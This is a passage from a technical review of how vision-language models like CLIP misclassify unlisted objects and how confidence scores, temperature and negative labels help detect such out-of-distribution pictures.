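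Here $y_{ij}$ is 1 if picture $i$ and text $j$ belong together and −1 if they don't, and $b$ is a number the model learns. A pair counts as a match when its similarity is above $-b\tau$, the same threshold for every pair. In the invented batch above, a threshold below 0.20 wrongly accepts the cat as "a dog" and a higher one wrongly rejects the slide, so training would now change the similarities.

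With the sigmoid loss, the level of similarity should mean more than it does in CLIP, but the evidence that it does is slight. A sigmoid score ranks pictures in the same order as raw similarity, so it is fairest to compare SigLIP with other models scored by raw similarity. In the deleted-name test, SigLIP's AUROC was 81.0%. ImageBind, which is about as accurate, got 79.2% from raw similarity, and LanguageBind got 81.6%. But ImageBind did better than SigLIP when scored by the entropy of its softmax probabilities, so even if SigLIP's similarity level is more meaningful, that did not give it an overall advantage. The models also differ in size and training data, so these small gaps may have nothing to do with the loss. On handwritten digits, De la Jara and colleagues found that raw similarity worked far better than MCM for SigLIP 2, but it also worked better for CLIP, so the sigmoid loss may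 not be the reason.

The sigmoid loss has not solved the problem, probably in part because users still normally take the highest-scoring name, and a low score changes nothing unless someone sets a threshold.

Another reason is that most of the non-matching texts in training are easy to reject. A picture of a Siamese cat is mostly compared with texts about cars, kitchens and football matches, and only occasionally with one about a Persian cat. A boundary that separates cats from kitchens may well accept "Persian cat" as a match for the Siamese. The threshold is also learned from internet captions, and images may typically have a different similarity to short prompts such as "A photo of a Persian cat". Miller and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations but do not test either.

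### Small differences, high confidence

Jiang and colleagues offer a rule of thumb, based on figures from earlier work, that CLIP's similarity is typically about 0.3 for a picture and text that match and about 0.1 for a pair that doesn't. The difference is often smaller among the names on a single list. On CIFAR-100, for example, Ren and colleagues measured averages of 0.26 and 0.20.

The narrow range of similarities is a problem because they also vary from one picture and name to the next, and this variation is large compared with the difference between matches and non-matches. If every match scored exactly 0.3 and every non-match exactly 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 would separate them perfectly. Ming and colleagues found that a known picture's best similarity is further above its average similarity than an unknown picture's is. They add that this difference can become small when the list has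 many classes.

The small temperature then turns small differences into high confidence. At 0.01, every extra 0.01 of similarity multiplies the odds of one name over another by $e$, or about 2.7. Imagine an unknown picture that has a similarity of 0.20 to one of 1,000 names and 0.10 to each of the others. Its best match is only halfway between a typical non-match and a typical match, but the softmax gives it a probability of

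$$\frac{1}{1+999\,e^{-10}} \approx 96\%$$

If the best similarity were 0.15 instead, the probability would be only 13%. Confidence on a long list therefore depends heavily on whether one name matches much better than the others, and an unlisted object that resembles one listed class can easily produce such a match.

Ming and colleagues observed that unknown pictures resembling nothing on the list tend to have roughly equal similarities to all the names. They suggest that this happens because contrastive training with a small temperature spreads vectors evenly over a sphere, and in a high-dimensional space (512 dimensions for CLIP's ViT-B/16 model), evenly spread points are nearly all the same distance from one another. They contrast this with conventional classifiers, whose training raises the score of the correct class and lowers all the others. A conventional classifier that gave every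 class a similar score would have a high loss, but CLIP's loss compares captions within a batch and never involves the class list.

In their formal analysis this evenness is an assumption, which they support with a plot of measured similarities. For an unknown picture, the assumption says that the second-best name is on average only slightly ahead of the names below it:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq \hat{y}}\left(s_{\hat{y}_2}-s_i\right) < \delta$$

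where $\hat{y}$ is the best name, $\hat{y}_2$ the second best, and $\delta$ a positive constant. It does not limit how far the best name is ahead of the second. A zebra with a similarity of 0.20 to "horse" and 0.10 to everything else satisfies the assumption perfectly and still gets a confident wrong label.

### The gap between pictures and words

CLIP maps images and texts into one space, but they occupy different parts of it. This separation, called the modality gap, helps explain why the similarity of a matching pair is typically about 0.3 rather than close to 1.

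The modality gap matters because a contrastive model uses the text vector of "dog" as a prototype, a vector that stands for all pictures in the class. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection* that text vectors are generally imperfect prototypes, and prove two theorems about how far these vectors fall short.

The first theorem describes the best possible prototypes in an idealised setting. Suppose that someone has $N$ labelled pictures with vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$, each of length 1. They look for one prototype $w_y$ per class, also of length 1, that minimises the usual classification loss:

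$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot w_{y_i}/\kappa}}{\sum_y e^{z_i\cdot w_y/\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ is a temperature and $y_i$ is the label of picture $i$. The best prototype $w_y^*$ then has the same direction as

$$\sum_{i\text{ in class }y}(1-\pi_{iy})\,z_i \;-\sum_{i\text{ not in class }y}\pi_{iy}\,z_i$$

where $\pi_{iy}$ is the probability that picture $i$ belongs to class $y$ according to the best prototypes. Pictures of dogs pull the "dog" prototype towards them, and the pull is stronger for dogs that are hard to recognise. Pictures of other things push it away in proportion to how much they look like dogs.

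The proof differentiates the loss and uses the fact that, at the best point on a sphere, the gradient can only point straight in or out. It leaves out the case where the pulls and pushes cancel exactly, because their sum then has no direction. The formula does not give the prototypes directly, because the probabilities on its right-hand side depend on them. The next step needs only the fact that the best prototype is a weighted sum of picture vectors and therefore lies in their span $S$, the set of all such sums.

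The second theorem compares this prototype with the text vector $r_y$. Part of the text vector may lie inside $S$ and part at right angles to it. The second part can't contribute to agreement with a prototype that lies entirely inside $S$, so the cosine similarity between the two is at most the length of the inside part. It follows that

$$\|r_y-w_y^*\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\left(1-\|\mathrm{Proj}_S(r_y)\|\right)$$

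where $\mathrm{Proj}_S(r_y)$ is the inside part. Adding this up over all classes gives the theorem. If the inside part has length 0.8, for example, the cosine similarity between the text vector and the best prototype is at most 0.8, and the squared distance between them is at least 0.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that rewording the prompt cannot close the gap by itself.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. If the picture vectors span the whole space, the inside part is the entire text vector, its length is 1, and the lower bound is zero. In a space with 512 dimensions, 512 pictures are enough to span it, provided that none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others. ImageNet has 1.28 million training pictures, so the theorem probably rules out very little there. A bound of zero leaves open whether the text vectors are good or bad prototypes.

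The outside part is at right angles to every picture in $S$, so it adds nothing to their similarity with the name. It affects those pictures only by leaving a shorter part inside $S$, which lowers their similarities. If every name loses the same proportion, the same name still scores highest, and the softmax behaves as if the temperature were somewhat higher. The outside part could do more harm with an unknown picture that lies partly outside the span of the known ones, because it could then raise or lower that picture's score for reasons unrelated to the known classes.

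Similarly, any displacement common to all the text vectors shifts all of a picture's similarities by the same amount, so the softmax cancels it. But the size of the shift can differ between pictures, which would make raw similarity less reliable for comparing them. This may be another reason why raw similarity does worse than the softmax for CLIP, though the theorems don't establish it.

"Best" in these theorems also means best at sorting labelled pictures. The loss does not reward low scores for unlisted objects, so a prototype that is ideal for telling dogs from horses may not be ideal for rejecting zebras. Hu and colleagues report better detection from a method that learns prototypes from the test pictures. But this method both moves the prototypes and gains information about those pictures, so its success does not show how much harm the gap causes. The theorems are proved under their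 assumptions and the gap is well documented, but how much it contributes to open-set errors is still conjecture.

### Unknown objects with familiar features

A model that recognises horses by their hooves, manes and four legs will give a zebra a fairly high score for "horse", because zebras have these features too. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the familiarity trap, where models tend to confidently mistake new categories for known ones that closely resemble them. It tests how much the degree of resemblance matters by placing unknown classes at increasing distances from the known ones in a hierarchy of categories.

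A more detailed account, the familiarity hypothesis, comes from work on conventional classifiers. Such a classifier turns a picture into feature activations, numbers that are high when it detects certain patterns. The score for each class is a weighted sum of these activations. A low top score is a fairly good sign that a picture shows something new. According to the hypothesis, the score is low mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the classifier detects anything new.

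Its proponents first trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, showed it pictures from all ten, and counted the features with an activation above 1 for each picture. Pictures of known classes had about 10 such features on average, while pictures of new classes had about 6.

They then looked at which features lowered the score. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and identified the features that responded to each object by blurring it in the pictures. They then showed the classifier 857 pictures of seven other kinds, including cats, cars and sofas. Almost all the variation in the top score came from features that count in favour of a class and weaken when its object is blurred. In the picture with the lowest top score, these features accounted for 6.2 of a total drop of about 7.5. Features that count against a class and respond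 to its object contributed only 0.1.

If the hypothesis is right, such a score should lead to two kinds of mistake. A dog half hidden behind a fence shows fewer familiar features, so the system may reject it as new. When a picture shows a dog next to an unfamiliar object, the dog keeps the score high and the system misses the object.

These experiments are good evidence for the explanation in conventional classifiers, but only part of it applies to CLIP. A conventional network trained on eight kinds of object may have few features for anything else. CLIP has presumably trained on many zebras and may have plenty of features for them, so an unlisted zebra won't necessarily produce weak activations. In conventional networks, new objects also tend to produce shorter vectors, which can help identify them. CLIP's score removes any such difference because cosine similarity divides by the vector's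 length.

Shared features probably still raise the score of a similar class in vision-language models, and results with CLIP fit this well. In Hu and colleagues' tests with ImageNet as the known classes, CLIP with the MCM score had an AUROC of 84.8% for far-OOD pictures but only 60.1% for near-OOD ones. Ming and colleagues' results show that resemblance can matter more than the length of the list. With 196 kinds of car as the known classes, CLIP accepted only 0.08% of unknown pictures at the threshold that keeps 95% of known ones. With 100 varied ImageNet classes, it accepted 32.6%. The unknown pictures in both tests came from the same four collections of wildlife, scenes and textures, which have much more in common with a varied list than with a list of cars.

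Sekeh and Wisell prove that unknown pictures are difficult to reject when their vectors align strongly with those of known pictures. They score each picture by its highest raw similarity, and define the score gap as the average score of known pictures minus that of unknown ones. When this gap is wide enough compared with the spread of the scores, some threshold is guaranteed to work well. Strong alignment makes the gap too narrow, so any threshold that keeps the known pictures accepts unknown ones at nearly the same guaranteed rate.

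The underlying idea fits into a single inequality. If a known picture has vector $z$ and an unknown one has vector $z'$, then for any name with text vector $t$,

$$|z\cdot t - z'\cdot t| \le \|z-z'\| = \sqrt{2-2\cos(z,z')}$$

Two pictures with nearly the same vector must have nearly the same similarity to every name, but this guarantee is weak unless the vectors are extremely close. Even if two pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their similarities to a name can differ by up to 0.45, more than twice the usual difference between a match and a non-match. This maximum difference falls below 0.2 only when the pictures' cosine similarity is above 0.98. For ordinary lookalikes such as zebras and horses, the measured error rates are therefore stronger evidence than this guarantee. Sekeh and Wisell's result is about raw similarity, so it does not directly cover the softmax scores that work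 better for CLIP.

### Rare concepts

Radford and colleagues suspected that CLIP did badly on some tasks because its training data contained too few relevant examples. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) tested the idea by comparing how often a concept occurs in pre-training data with how accurately models classify it. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{number of occurrences})$$

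Each tenfold increase in examples then adds about the same number of percentage points. For instance, if going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept added five points, the next five would require another 9,000 examples, and the five after that another 90,000. Collecting more data at random therefore improves the recognition of rare things slowly.

The main analysis left out concepts that never occurred in the pretraining data. When *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* added them back, average accuracy on them was significantly lower than on concepts that did occur, and the gap was especially large for very common concepts. This supports the view that exposure matters, but it does little to establish the exact shape of the curve, since many other rising curves would also put these concepts at the bottom. The correlation also doesn't show that frequency is the only cause. Rare concepts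 may also be harder because many of them, such as species of beetle, closely resemble one another, and because their names may be ambiguous or seldom appear in captions.

The relation between a concept's frequency in the training data and the model's accuracy has been measured only for pictures whose correct name is on the list. Its role in open-set errors is conjecture, but it could plausibly contribute in two ways. If a listed class is rare, its own pictures may match its name so weakly that a threshold low enough to accept them also accepts many unknown pictures. If an unlisted object is rare, the image encoder may capture only the features it shares with common things, so a deep-sea worm might end up close to "snake".

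Rarity cannot be the main cause of CLIP's errors in the deleted-name test, because CLIP classified most of those photographs correctly when the right name was on the list. Rarity probably matters more for medical slides, unusual species and new products. Even when the list includes the right name for one of these inputs, the model may be unable to match it to the picture.

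## Can the model's own confidence reveal an unknown input?

The easiest way to look for unknown inputs is to reuse the similarities the model has already computed. This requires no training, example pictures or names beyond the known classes. The results range from useful to almost worthless, depending on the method for turning the similarities into a single score.

### Scores from one set of similarities

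Take a picture with similarities $s_1, \dots, s_K$ to the $K$ names on the list, and let $p_1, \dots, p_K$ be its softmax probabilities. The common scores, all meant to be higher for known pictures, are:

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | $\max_k s_k$ | the best name matches well |
| Softmax confidence | $\max_k p_k$ | the best name matches better than the others |
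| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | a few names have most of the probability |
| Energy score | $T\log\sum_k e^{s_k/T}$ | one or more names match well |

In the energy score, $T$ is a temperature.

Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022, is softmax confidence with a much higher temperature:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

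CLIP learns a temperature of 0.01 during pre-training, as *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) notes, whereas MCM normally uses 1.

### Why the temperature matters

Changing the temperature can't change which name wins. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proves that it preserves the complete ranking of the names for any one picture. But it can change the ranking of different pictures, and a detector depends on that ranking. Compare a known husky with the unknown picture from the earlier three-name example:

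| Picture | Similarities | Score at temperature 0.01 | Score at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known husky | 0.32 (husky), 0.315 (malamute), 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.349 |
| Unknown picture | 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.339 |

At 0.01, the unknown picture looks safer than the husky. At 1, the order is right. It switches at a temperature of about 0.03.

With a small temperature, only the closest competitors matter. The husky loses confidence because "malamute" is also on the list and matches almost as well, although two good matches are hardly a sign that the picture shows something unknown. With a large temperature, every name counts about equally. Since $e^{-x} \approx 1-x$ for small $x$, the score becomes approximately

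$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{s_{\max}-\bar{s}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity and $\bar{s}$ the average over all names. The husky's best match is 0.048 above its average and the unknown picture's is 0.017 above.

This approximation also explains why Ming and colleagues found similar performance at all temperatures from 0.5 to 100. Once the temperature is large compared with the differences between similarities, raising it further pushes every score towards $1/K$ but hardly changes the order of the scores. However, the scores no longer work as probabilities. In one of their tests with 100 names, the threshold was about 0.011, barely above the minimum of 0.01.

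A temperature of 1 may not suit every model and task. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats the best temperature as dependent on the dataset. *Language as a Label* (2025) found that SigLIP's scores on photographs of everyday postures were flatter than those of models trained with a softmax, and that its top-scoring name led by less.

### Why relative scores beat raw similarity

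MCM clearly beats the scores that keep the overall level of similarity, even though it ignores that level, which seems like exactly the information needed to spot a picture that matches nothing. The table gives averages for CLIP (ViT-B/16) with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and four far-OOD collections as unknown: iNaturalist, two scene collections (SUN and Places) and a texture collection.

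| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.8% | 42.7% |
| Highest similarity | 83.6% | 69.1% |
| Energy score | 79.6% | 82.2% |
| Variance of the similarities | 73.0% | 78.1% |
| Lead of the best name over the second | 70.2% | 89.2% |
| Negative entropy | 62.3% | 92.4% |

The energy figures come from a 2026 table by Hu and colleagues and the rest from Ming and colleagues.

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They found that the average similarity to all the names was often about the same for known and unknown pictures, but known pictures had a higher best match and lower similarities to the other names than unknown ones. If the average is the same for both groups, it can't help to tell them apart, but it still varies from picture to picture, which adds noise to the raw score. Subtracting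 the average removes this noise and loses little useful information.

The same finding explains the poor result of the energy score. If $S_{\text{MCM}}$ has the same temperature $T$, then

$$T\log\sum_j e^{s_j/T} = s_{\max} - T\log S_{\text{MCM}}$$

Since $S_{\text{MCM}}$ is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the last term raises the energy score, by the most when MCM is low. If two pictures have equally good best matches, the one that also matches many other names gets the higher energy score, although that pattern is more typical of unknown pictures.

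The order is reversed for conventional classifiers, where the energy score works better than softmax confidence. When Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors with ImageNet labels, the energy score had an FPR95 of 35.9%, compared with 59.9% for softmax confidence. Training with labels raises the correct class's score, so the size of the scores is informative in these classifiers.

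Entropy fails for a different reason. At a temperature of 1, it ranks pictures almost exactly by the variance of their similarities, and when the list of names is long, one strong match barely affects the variance. Suppose a picture's similarities to 1,000 names have a standard deviation of 0.02 and its best match is 0.1 above the average. The best match then contributes about a fortieth as much to the variance as the other names do together. Entropy may do better at lower temperatures. In Miller and colleagues' deleted-name test, it worked better than raw similarity for ImageBind.

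Liang and colleagues' own score, LogitGap, is the average lead of the best name over the others:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq\hat{y}}\left(s_{\max}-s_j\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the best name. They report that it beats MCM, and they prove that it accepts no more unknown pictures than MCM does if MCM's temperature is above $2(K-1)$. For ImageNet that means a temperature above 1,998, where the two scores rank pictures almost identically, so the proof says little about MCM in practice. Even at a temperature of 1, the approximation above shows that they should rank pictures in nearly the same order. Any real gain therefore probably comes from a refinement that averages over only the $N$ best-matching names. Names that have nothing to do with the picture mostly add noise. Liang and colleagues choose $N$ using at most 100 known pictures, from which they also make artificial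 unknown ones, so this version needs slightly more than a list of names.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ming and colleagues also give a theorem in favour of MCM. It uses their assumption that an unknown picture is about equally similar to most names, with its second-best name on average less than $\delta$ ahead of the names below it. Let $\lambda$ be the threshold for MCM, $\lambda^{\text{raw}}$ the threshold for the highest similarity, and $s_2$ the picture's second-highest similarity. According to the theorem, MCM accepts no more unknown pictures than the raw score does if its temperature is above

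$$T = \frac{\lambda(K-1)(\lambda^{\text{raw}}+\delta-s_2)}{K\lambda-1}$$

The proof starts from an unknown picture that MCM accepts. Because $e^x \ge 1+x$, the best name's similarity must exceed the others' by a certain average amount. By the assumption, it must also exceed the second-best name's similarity by most of that amount. If the temperature is above $T$, the highest similarity must then exceed $\lambda^{\text{raw}}$, so the raw score accepts the picture too.

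This only compares MCM with one weak alternative, so both scores could still accept nearly all unknown pictures.

$T$ is also not a constant, because it contains $s_2$, which differs between pictures, and $\lambda$, which depends on the temperature. As the temperature rises, the threshold that keeps 95% of known pictures moves towards $1/K$. The denominator then shrinks and $T$ rises too, so a higher temperature does not by itself satisfy the condition.

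Ming and colleagues checked the condition with 100 ImageNet classes and pictures from iNaturalist. They read approximate values off their plots ($\lambda = 0.011$, $\lambda^{\text{raw}} = 0.26$, $\delta = 0.03$ and $s_2 = 0.23$) and got $T \approx 0.65$, which is below their temperature of 1. But a threshold of 0.0105, which also rounds to 0.011, would give $T \approx 1.25$, and an unknown picture with a second-best similarity of 0.19 instead of 0.23 would give 1.09. Both are above the temperature, so the check is too sensitive to show that the guarantee applies to all these pictures. MCM's measured improvement is better evidence. Its FPR95 in the same test was 22.6 percentage points lower than that of the raw score.

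### How performance changes with the list

In Hu and colleagues' 2026 table, MCM with CLIP (ViT-B/16) has an average AUROC of 90.82% and an FPR95 of 43.93% on ImageNet, close to the original results. The unknown images are all far-OOD, and near-OOD images are harder to detect.

Unknown inputs are much easier to detect when the list of classes is short. The next table gives Ming and colleagues' averages over the same four unknown collections. They did not report the raw score for 100 ImageNet classes.

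| Known classes | MCM: AUROC | MCM: FPR95 | Highest similarity: AUROC | Highest similarity: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 99.78% | 0.33% | 99.46% | 2.22% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 99.32% | 2.60% | 97.71% | 13.93% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 94.48% | 32.58% | – | – |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 90.77% | 42.74% | 83.59% | 69.08% |
| Cars | 99.89% | 0.08% | 99.98% | 0.07% |
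| Pets | 99.62% | 1.70% | 99.95% | 0.14% |
| Food | 99.43% | 1.86% | 99.28% | 2.37% |

MCM accepts almost no unknown pictures when given a list of 10 ImageNet classes, but over 40% of them when given a list of 1,000. The longer lists are also more varied, so length is not the only cause of the increase.

The last three rows show that relative scores are not always better. For cars and pets, raw similarity does slightly better than MCM. A landscape presumably matches every dog breed badly, so its low overall similarity helps identify it as unknown. With 1,000 varied names, most pictures match something fairly well, so overall similarity is much less informative. Someone with a narrow list of names could reasonably try both scores.

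A larger model helps somewhat. With CLIP (ViT-L/14), MCM's FPR95 on the full ImageNet list fell to 38.2%, and averaging the text vectors of five prompts for each name lowered it to 35.2%. Textures remained the hardest of the four collections, and the larger model accepted slightly more of its images than the smaller one (59.9% against 57.8%).

### Looking at parts of the picture

A photograph of a stretcher usually shows people as well. CLIP's image encoder (in the ViT-B/16 version) computes features for a 14-by-14 grid of regions and combines them into one vector for the whole picture, without using the user's list of classes. If that vector mostly reflects the people, "stretcher" may match it poorly, and MCM may reject the picture as unknown even though "stretcher" is on the list.

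Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, compare each region with the names separately. They skip the step that combines the regions, map each region's features into the shared space, and apply the MCM formula to every region. The highest regional score then joins the score for the whole picture:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + w \max_i S_{\text{MCM}}(\text{region } i)$$

The weight $w$ is 0.5 for ImageNet and 1 for collections with several objects in each picture. On ImageNet, GL-MCM lowered the average FPR95 from 42.7% to 35.3%, but AUROC rose only from 90.8% to 91.5%. The contrast is greater in Hu and colleagues' table, where GL-MCM's FPR95 is almost nine points lower than MCM's but its AUROC is practically the same. FPR95 depends on the known pictures with the lowest scores, and the regional scores probably help these pictures most.

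Regional scores work only as a supplement. On their own, they had an FPR95 of 73.6%, because a large object can spread over many regions, none of which shows enough of it. The benefit of the combination also varies by dataset and CLIP version. It cut FPR95 from 30.9% to 17.4% on iNaturalist but slightly lowered AUROC on textures. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, it improved results on textures and scenes but not on iNaturalist.

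The method suits pictures with several objects. Miyai and colleagues built a test from COCO in which each known picture contains objects of one known class and at least one unknown class. The method lowered FPR95 from 74.0% to 62.2%, but most unknown pictures were still accepted. The test counts a picture as known if an object of a known class appears anywhere in it. A user who wants to reject pictures containing unknown objects would need the opposite rule.

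Temperature affects the regional score too. When Miyai and colleagues used CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01 instead of 1, FPR95 on ImageNet rose from 35.3% to 50.7%. They also replaced the softmax with other scores for both the whole image and its regions. The highest similarity gave an AUROC of 86.1% on ImageNet, while entropy and variance each gave only about 68%.

### Checking an adapted model against the original

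Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Similarity*, correct the similarities with the output of the original, frozen CLIP model, which they call a prior. Their method, MM-Log, also trains an adapted copy of the model on a few labelled pictures per class, so it needs more than class names.

Each picture has a frozen vector $z_0$ and an adapted one $z_a$, and each name likewise has $t_0$ and $t_a$. MM-Log adds up all four similarities between them:

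$$S = z_0\cdot t_0 + z_0\cdot t_a + z_a\cdot t_0 + z_a\cdot t_a$$

It then turns these sums into an energy score. The sums are meant to guard against shortcuts the adapted model may learn in training, such as treating snow as evidence for "husky". The adapted model may then mistake an unknown picture with snow for a husky, but the picture must also match the original model's vectors to get a high total. The results below are averages for ImageNet and the four far-OOD collections.

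| Similarities used | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen picture, frozen name | 90.7% | 42.6% |
| Adapted picture, adapted name | 89.7% | 45.9% |
| Sum of these two | 90.0% | 46.6% |
| Adapted name with both picture vectors | 94.6% | 21.4% |
| All four | 95.7% | 18.5% |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't quite fit the explanation. Adding the frozen model's similarity to the adapted model's should already expose a picture that only the adapted model misclassifies, yet this sum did no better than the frozen model alone. Nearly all the gain comes from comparing adapted names with frozen picture vectors. Training also uses these mixed similarities to keep the adapted vectors close to the original ones, which may be their main benefit. It is also puzzling that the frozen model's AUROC has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, since that row involves no training. The smaller differences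 in the table therefore deserve little weight.

Tamang and colleagues prove that the total can't exceed $4\cos(\delta/2)$. Here $\delta$ is the angle between the frozen and adapted vectors of either the picture or the name, whichever is larger, so strong disagreement between the vectors limits the score. They note that this shows the score is sensitive to disagreement, and that whether unknown pictures cause more disagreement is an empirical question. The limit is also very loose. They can guarantee a threshold that separates known from unknown pictures only if $\delta$ is more than twice the largest angle between any picture vector and name vector of a known picture. At CLIP's typical similarity of 0.3 for a matching pair, that angle is already about 73 degrees, so $\delta$ would have to exceed 145 degrees. The theorem therefore gives the measured results little support.

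### What these scores miss

Suppose a picture of a zebra has a similarity of 0.30 to "horse" and 0.15 to both "cat" and "dog". Its MCM score at temperature 1 is 0.367, higher than the husky's 0.349, and at temperature 0.01 it is almost 1. A picture of a horse in an unusual pose could have the same three similarities. Any score computed from those similarities alone will be the same for both pictures, whatever its formula or temperature.

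The problem is worst with short lists. A list of three names reduces CLIP's 512-number vector for a picture to three similarities. A list of 1,000 names keeps much more information, but MCM then reduces it to little more than the best name's lead over the average.

A single confidence score also mixes up two kinds of doubt, which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure separately in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*. They model each class as a cloud of picture vectors. One measure, $-\log P(x)$, is high when a picture lies far from all the clouds. The other, the entropy of the class probabilities, is high when the picture lies between several clouds. A dog that could be a husky or a malamute is ambiguous but typical of the known classes, while a bridge is unlike any of them. Both can get a low confidence score, but the system should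 reject only the bridge. This approach needs training pictures, and it would still miss a zebra whose vector lies inside the cloud for horses.

The similarities also don't show whether a better name is missing from the list. Deleting "Siamese cat" doesn't change the photograph's similarity to "Persian cat" or any other remaining name. If "Persian cat" now has a clear lead, the score will be high. Detecting that the photograph shows something else requires information from outside the list, such as other names or example pictures.

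## Does it help to name what should be rejected?

The simplest addition is negative labels, which are names put on the list only to give unknown pictures something to match. If the sorter of cats, dogs and horses also has "zebra" as a negative label, a picture of a zebra can match that instead of "horse", and the system can reject it. But the user rarely knows in advance what will turn up.

### Random words

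Miller and colleagues tried random, meaningless strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", as negative labels. They added them to the list of ImageNet names in the deleted-name test and rejected every picture whose best match was a random string. The table shows the results with 2,500 strings. Recall is based on the softmax score, or the sigmoid score for SigLIP.

| Model | Open-set errors left, of 50,000 | Accuracy without and with strings | Recall at 95% precision without and with strings |
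|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35,092 | 62.1% → 57.3% | 3.4% → 1.6% |
| ALIGN | 37,738 | 65.2% → 61.2% | 8.3% → 8.9% |
| CoCa | 34,360 | 63.4% → 58.2% | 3.4% → 6.0% |
| SigLIP | 26,110 | 75.7% → 69.0% | 5.2% → 2.4% |
| ImageBind | 22,872 | 76.8% → 68.4% | 5.0% → 8.3% |
| LanguageBind | 21,230 | 78.5% → 69.1% | 10.5% → 11.7% |

Adding the strings removed more than half of ImageBind's errors, but the model also assigned them to about 4,200 pictures that it had previously classified correctly. The first 500 strings removed about eight errors for every correct answer lost, while the next 2,000 removed fewer than four.

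The last column slightly overstates recall, which appears to be a share of only the correct answers that remain after the strings are added. Even so, recall hardly improves for most of the models. Adding the strings removed 30% of CLIP's errors, but CLIP kept fewer correct answers at 95% precision than before.

Many of the errors that random strings remove were already easy to catch. A random string is unlikely to match any picture well, so it usually scores highest only when no listed name scores clearly above the others. Softmax confidence is already low in those cases, so a threshold would have rejected the picture without the strings. Miller and colleagues found that adding 500 strings removed only errors of this kind from CLIP and ALIGN. A confident error, such as labelling a Siamese cat "Persian cat", would remain. For ImageBind, the strings also removed some confident errors, which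 is consistent with its larger improvement.

Miller and colleagues also tried random vectors instead of words as negative labels, drawing them with the same mean and spread as the class-name vectors. The effect varied by model. Adding 2,500 random vectors removed fewer than 1,000 of LanguageBind's 50,000 errors. It removed all but 2,258 of SigLIP's errors, but SigLIP's accuracy fell to 21.1%. Some negative labels also work far better than others. For example, the string "awy" was unusually good at catching ImageBind's errors, though Miller and colleagues do not explain why.

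### Choosing words that are far from the known classes

NegLabel, the method of Jiang and colleagues, uses real words and picks them for their distance from the known classes:

1. It takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet as candidates.
2. The text encoder turns each candidate and each class name into a vector, and the program computes all the similarities between them. The lower the similarity, the greater the distance.
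3. Each candidate gets the 5th percentile of its distances from the class names. With 1,000 classes, this is its distance from roughly the 50th closest name. Using the closest name instead would let a single odd class rule out a useful candidate.
4. The 10,000 candidates with the greatest distance become the negative labels.
5. A picture's score is the share of the softmax that falls on the known classes. If $s_1, \dots, s_K$ are its similarities to the known classes and $n_1, \dots, n_M$ its similarities to the negative labels, then

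$$S = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{n_j/\tau}}$$

6. In practice, the program splits the negative labels into 100 groups of 100, computes this score for each group and takes the average.

Choosing the negative labels takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and scoring takes about a millisecond per picture. The negative labels affect only the score, so an accepted picture gets the same name as it would without them.

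The numerator of the NegLabel score adds up all the known classes, so it doesn't matter which of them a picture matches. One ImageNet photograph shows a husky in a shark costume. CLIP labels it "great white shark" and also gives some probability to other dog breeds, so its confidence in any single name is low. Because all these names are known classes, the score stays high and the system accepts the picture. The husky's label is wrong, but FPR95 doesn't measure that error.

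### A wolf at the door

Suppose the known classes are "dog", "cat" and "bird", and someone uploads a picture of a wolf with similarities of 0.24, 0.19 and 0.18 to them. There are two negative labels: "wolf", with a similarity of 0.26, and another word with 0.15. At a temperature of 0.01, the score is

$$\frac{e^{24}+e^{19}+e^{18}}{e^{24}+e^{19}+e^{18}+e^{26}+e^{15}} \approx 0.12$$

and the system rejects the wolf. But "wolf" is close to "dog" in meaning, and NegLabel looks for words that are far from the known classes. If it drops "wolf" and the best remaining negative label has a similarity of 0.19, the score becomes

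$$\frac{e^{24}+e^{19}+e^{18}}{e^{24}+e^{19}+e^{18}+e^{19}+e^{15}} \approx 0.99$$

and the wolf passes as a dog. The rule that protects real dogs from rejection also removes the names that would catch the animals most like them.

The small temperature is essential. At a temperature of 1, which suits MCM, adding "wolf" to the list only lowers the wolf's score from 0.61 to 0.60. With negative labels, unlike in MCM, the score should depend on whether the best match is a known class or a negative label, so only the names near the top should count. On the full benchmark, increasing NegLabel's temperature from 0.01 to 1 raised FPR95 from 25.4% to 52.9%.

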